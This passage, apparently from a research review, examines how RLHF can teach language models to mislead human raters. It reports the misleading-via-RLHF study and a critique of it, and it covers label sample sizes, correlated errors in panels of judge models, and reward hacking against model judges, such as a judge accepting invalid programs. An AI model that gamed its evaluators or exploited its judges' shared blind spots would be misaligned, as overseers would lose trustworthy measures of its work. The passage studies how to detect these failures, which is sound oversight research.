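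The policies had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the team trained them with PPO against one of two reward models, one built from judgments of such arguments and the other from general chat preferences. For programming, the proxy score was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The team chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, so the proxy and the raters would miss similar errors. The proxy correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two raters did with each other (0.63) and better than the full test suite did (0.49).

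| Task and proxy | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong human verdicts | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' true correctness barely changed. Even a perfect proxy, measured against the programmers' verdicts, would have seemed 69% accurate before training and 54% after. In the first row, the raters were wrong more than half the time after training, partly because the team counted "unsure" as a rejection.

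The last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong, probably about 100 per row, since the team balanced most of its sample between right and wrong answers. With that many questions, an increase has a standard error of about 7 points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain them, because raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540). When the team trained policies on the answer key instead, correctness improved and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

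*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar divergence. RLHF raised the share of answers with the top evaluator rating by 48% and, on one benchmark, the frequency of unverified claims by 56%.

### Criticism of the human study

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training setup may have caused much of the effect. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received no passage. A policy trained under these conditions can learn only to sound right.

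A rerun of the version with the general reward model gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, used the newer Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When the passages were again cut short for the policy and withheld from the reward model, but the newer model and the reasoning were kept, accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward climbed. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but the older model or the lack of reasoning must have contributed to the original decline.

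Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if faults like this accounted for most of the effect in that task.

A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team, who say that cutting long inputs is common in reinforcement learning software and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They maintain that the misleading behavior was unintended.

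The critique seriously weakens the study as evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, but it weakens the finding about human labels less. The raters did have the full passage, and they still accepted many more of the policy's wrong answers after training than before. However the policy was trained, a team using human verdicts made in three minutes as its gold label would have thought that training had helped.

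### How many labels a checkpoint needs

Even reliable human labels are expensive in the numbers required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent pairs, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)².

| Fall in measured accuracy | Pairs per checkpoint |
|---|---|
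| 70% to 60% | 350 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,370 |
| 62% to 59% (a true fall from 70% to 65%, with 20% wrong labels) | 4,160 |

At three minutes per verdict, people would need 69 hours to judge 1,370 pairs. Judging that many at each of 20 checkpoints would take 1,370 hours and cost $41,000 to $82,000, based on the $1.50 to $3 per verdict that Wen and colleagues paid in the reading task. Their whole study used 150 hours. This helps explain why researchers replaced people with gold models once they wanted curves for dozens of proxies.

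Several pairs from one prompt give less information than the same number from separate prompts. If each prompt supplies m pairs whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the total number of pairs must grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ to give the same precision. With ten pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the number required rises from 1,370 to about 2,600.

A fixed budget goes further on single labels for new pairs than on three labels per pair with a majority vote. If each label is wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, and the number of pairs in the last row of the table falls to 2,310. But those pairs need 6,920 labels, compared with 4,160 for single labels. A second label on a few hundred pairs from both early and late checkpoints is still worth buying, because only repeated labels can show whether the labelers have begun to disagree more with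 each other.

### Checks on late checkpoints

The reasoning-judge study suggests using several judges or prompts to produce the gold label, but the benefit is smaller than the number of judges implies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another, taking the majority of 100 human labels as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the same formula as for pairs that share a prompt, nine such votes are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with that correlation would never bring the total above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 (9%) of them, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. A test on preference pairs from RewardBench gave a similar figure of 2.0 votes.

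Those items were fixed in advance, but a policy in training can move toward exactly the answers that every judge overrates. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that a panel can't by itself rank errors that all its members endorse. A widening split between gold models is therefore a good warning sign, but their continued agreement is only weak evidence that the labels are right. It helps if at least one gold model comes from a different developer than the others and had no part in labeling the proxy's training data. A small set of human labels is another check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels, which is a sign of shared errors.

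Human spot checks of a handful of answers are enough to reveal a habit as common as the refusals in the reasoning-judge study. Rarer faults require more reading. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, a reader needs 59 randomly chosen answers for a fault that occurs in 5% of answers, and 299 for one that occurs in 1%. The reader also has to recognize the fault. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own models can be misled too, so people who read answers from late checkpoints should have the source text, tools and ample time.

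Published checks of model judges are often too small to measure their error rates. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) compared its labels with human ratings on 40 items and found one false positive and one false negative. Two errors in 40 are compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 17%. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used 120 items, on which the judges agreed with human annotators 88% of the time and two annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time. But each combination of judge and setting had only 15 items, and in one combination the judge flagged 8 answers while both annotators flagged 11. These checks should also include answers from late in training, because a judge that is accurate on early answers may not be accurate on later ones.

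Developers can mix some problems with answer keys into a run that otherwise depends on a judge. A key also helps show what caused a gap between the judge and the key. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, with the same algorithm and data, this gap moved by less than 1 point. However, a policy might exploit the judge only on prompts without a key, and the problems with keys would not reveal this.

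Even a partial check can catch a failure that a judge misses. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, reran an evaluation of a coding model that had been trained against a 72-billion-parameter judge. The share of answers that were not valid Python rose from 0.4% in the first run to 67% in the second, but the share of problems on which the judge approved at least one of 32 attempts fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. The judge accepted 61% of the invalid programs, none of which passed the tests. A syntax check would have caught the invalid programs without running any code. Fetanat never found the cause, which may be a fault in loading the model rather than an effect of training.

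In the same study, the tests for one of the two benchmarks could reject a correct program because the prompts left out the function name that the tests required. In a separate run with the names supplied, the untrained model solved 79% of problems at least once in 128 attempts, up from 12%.
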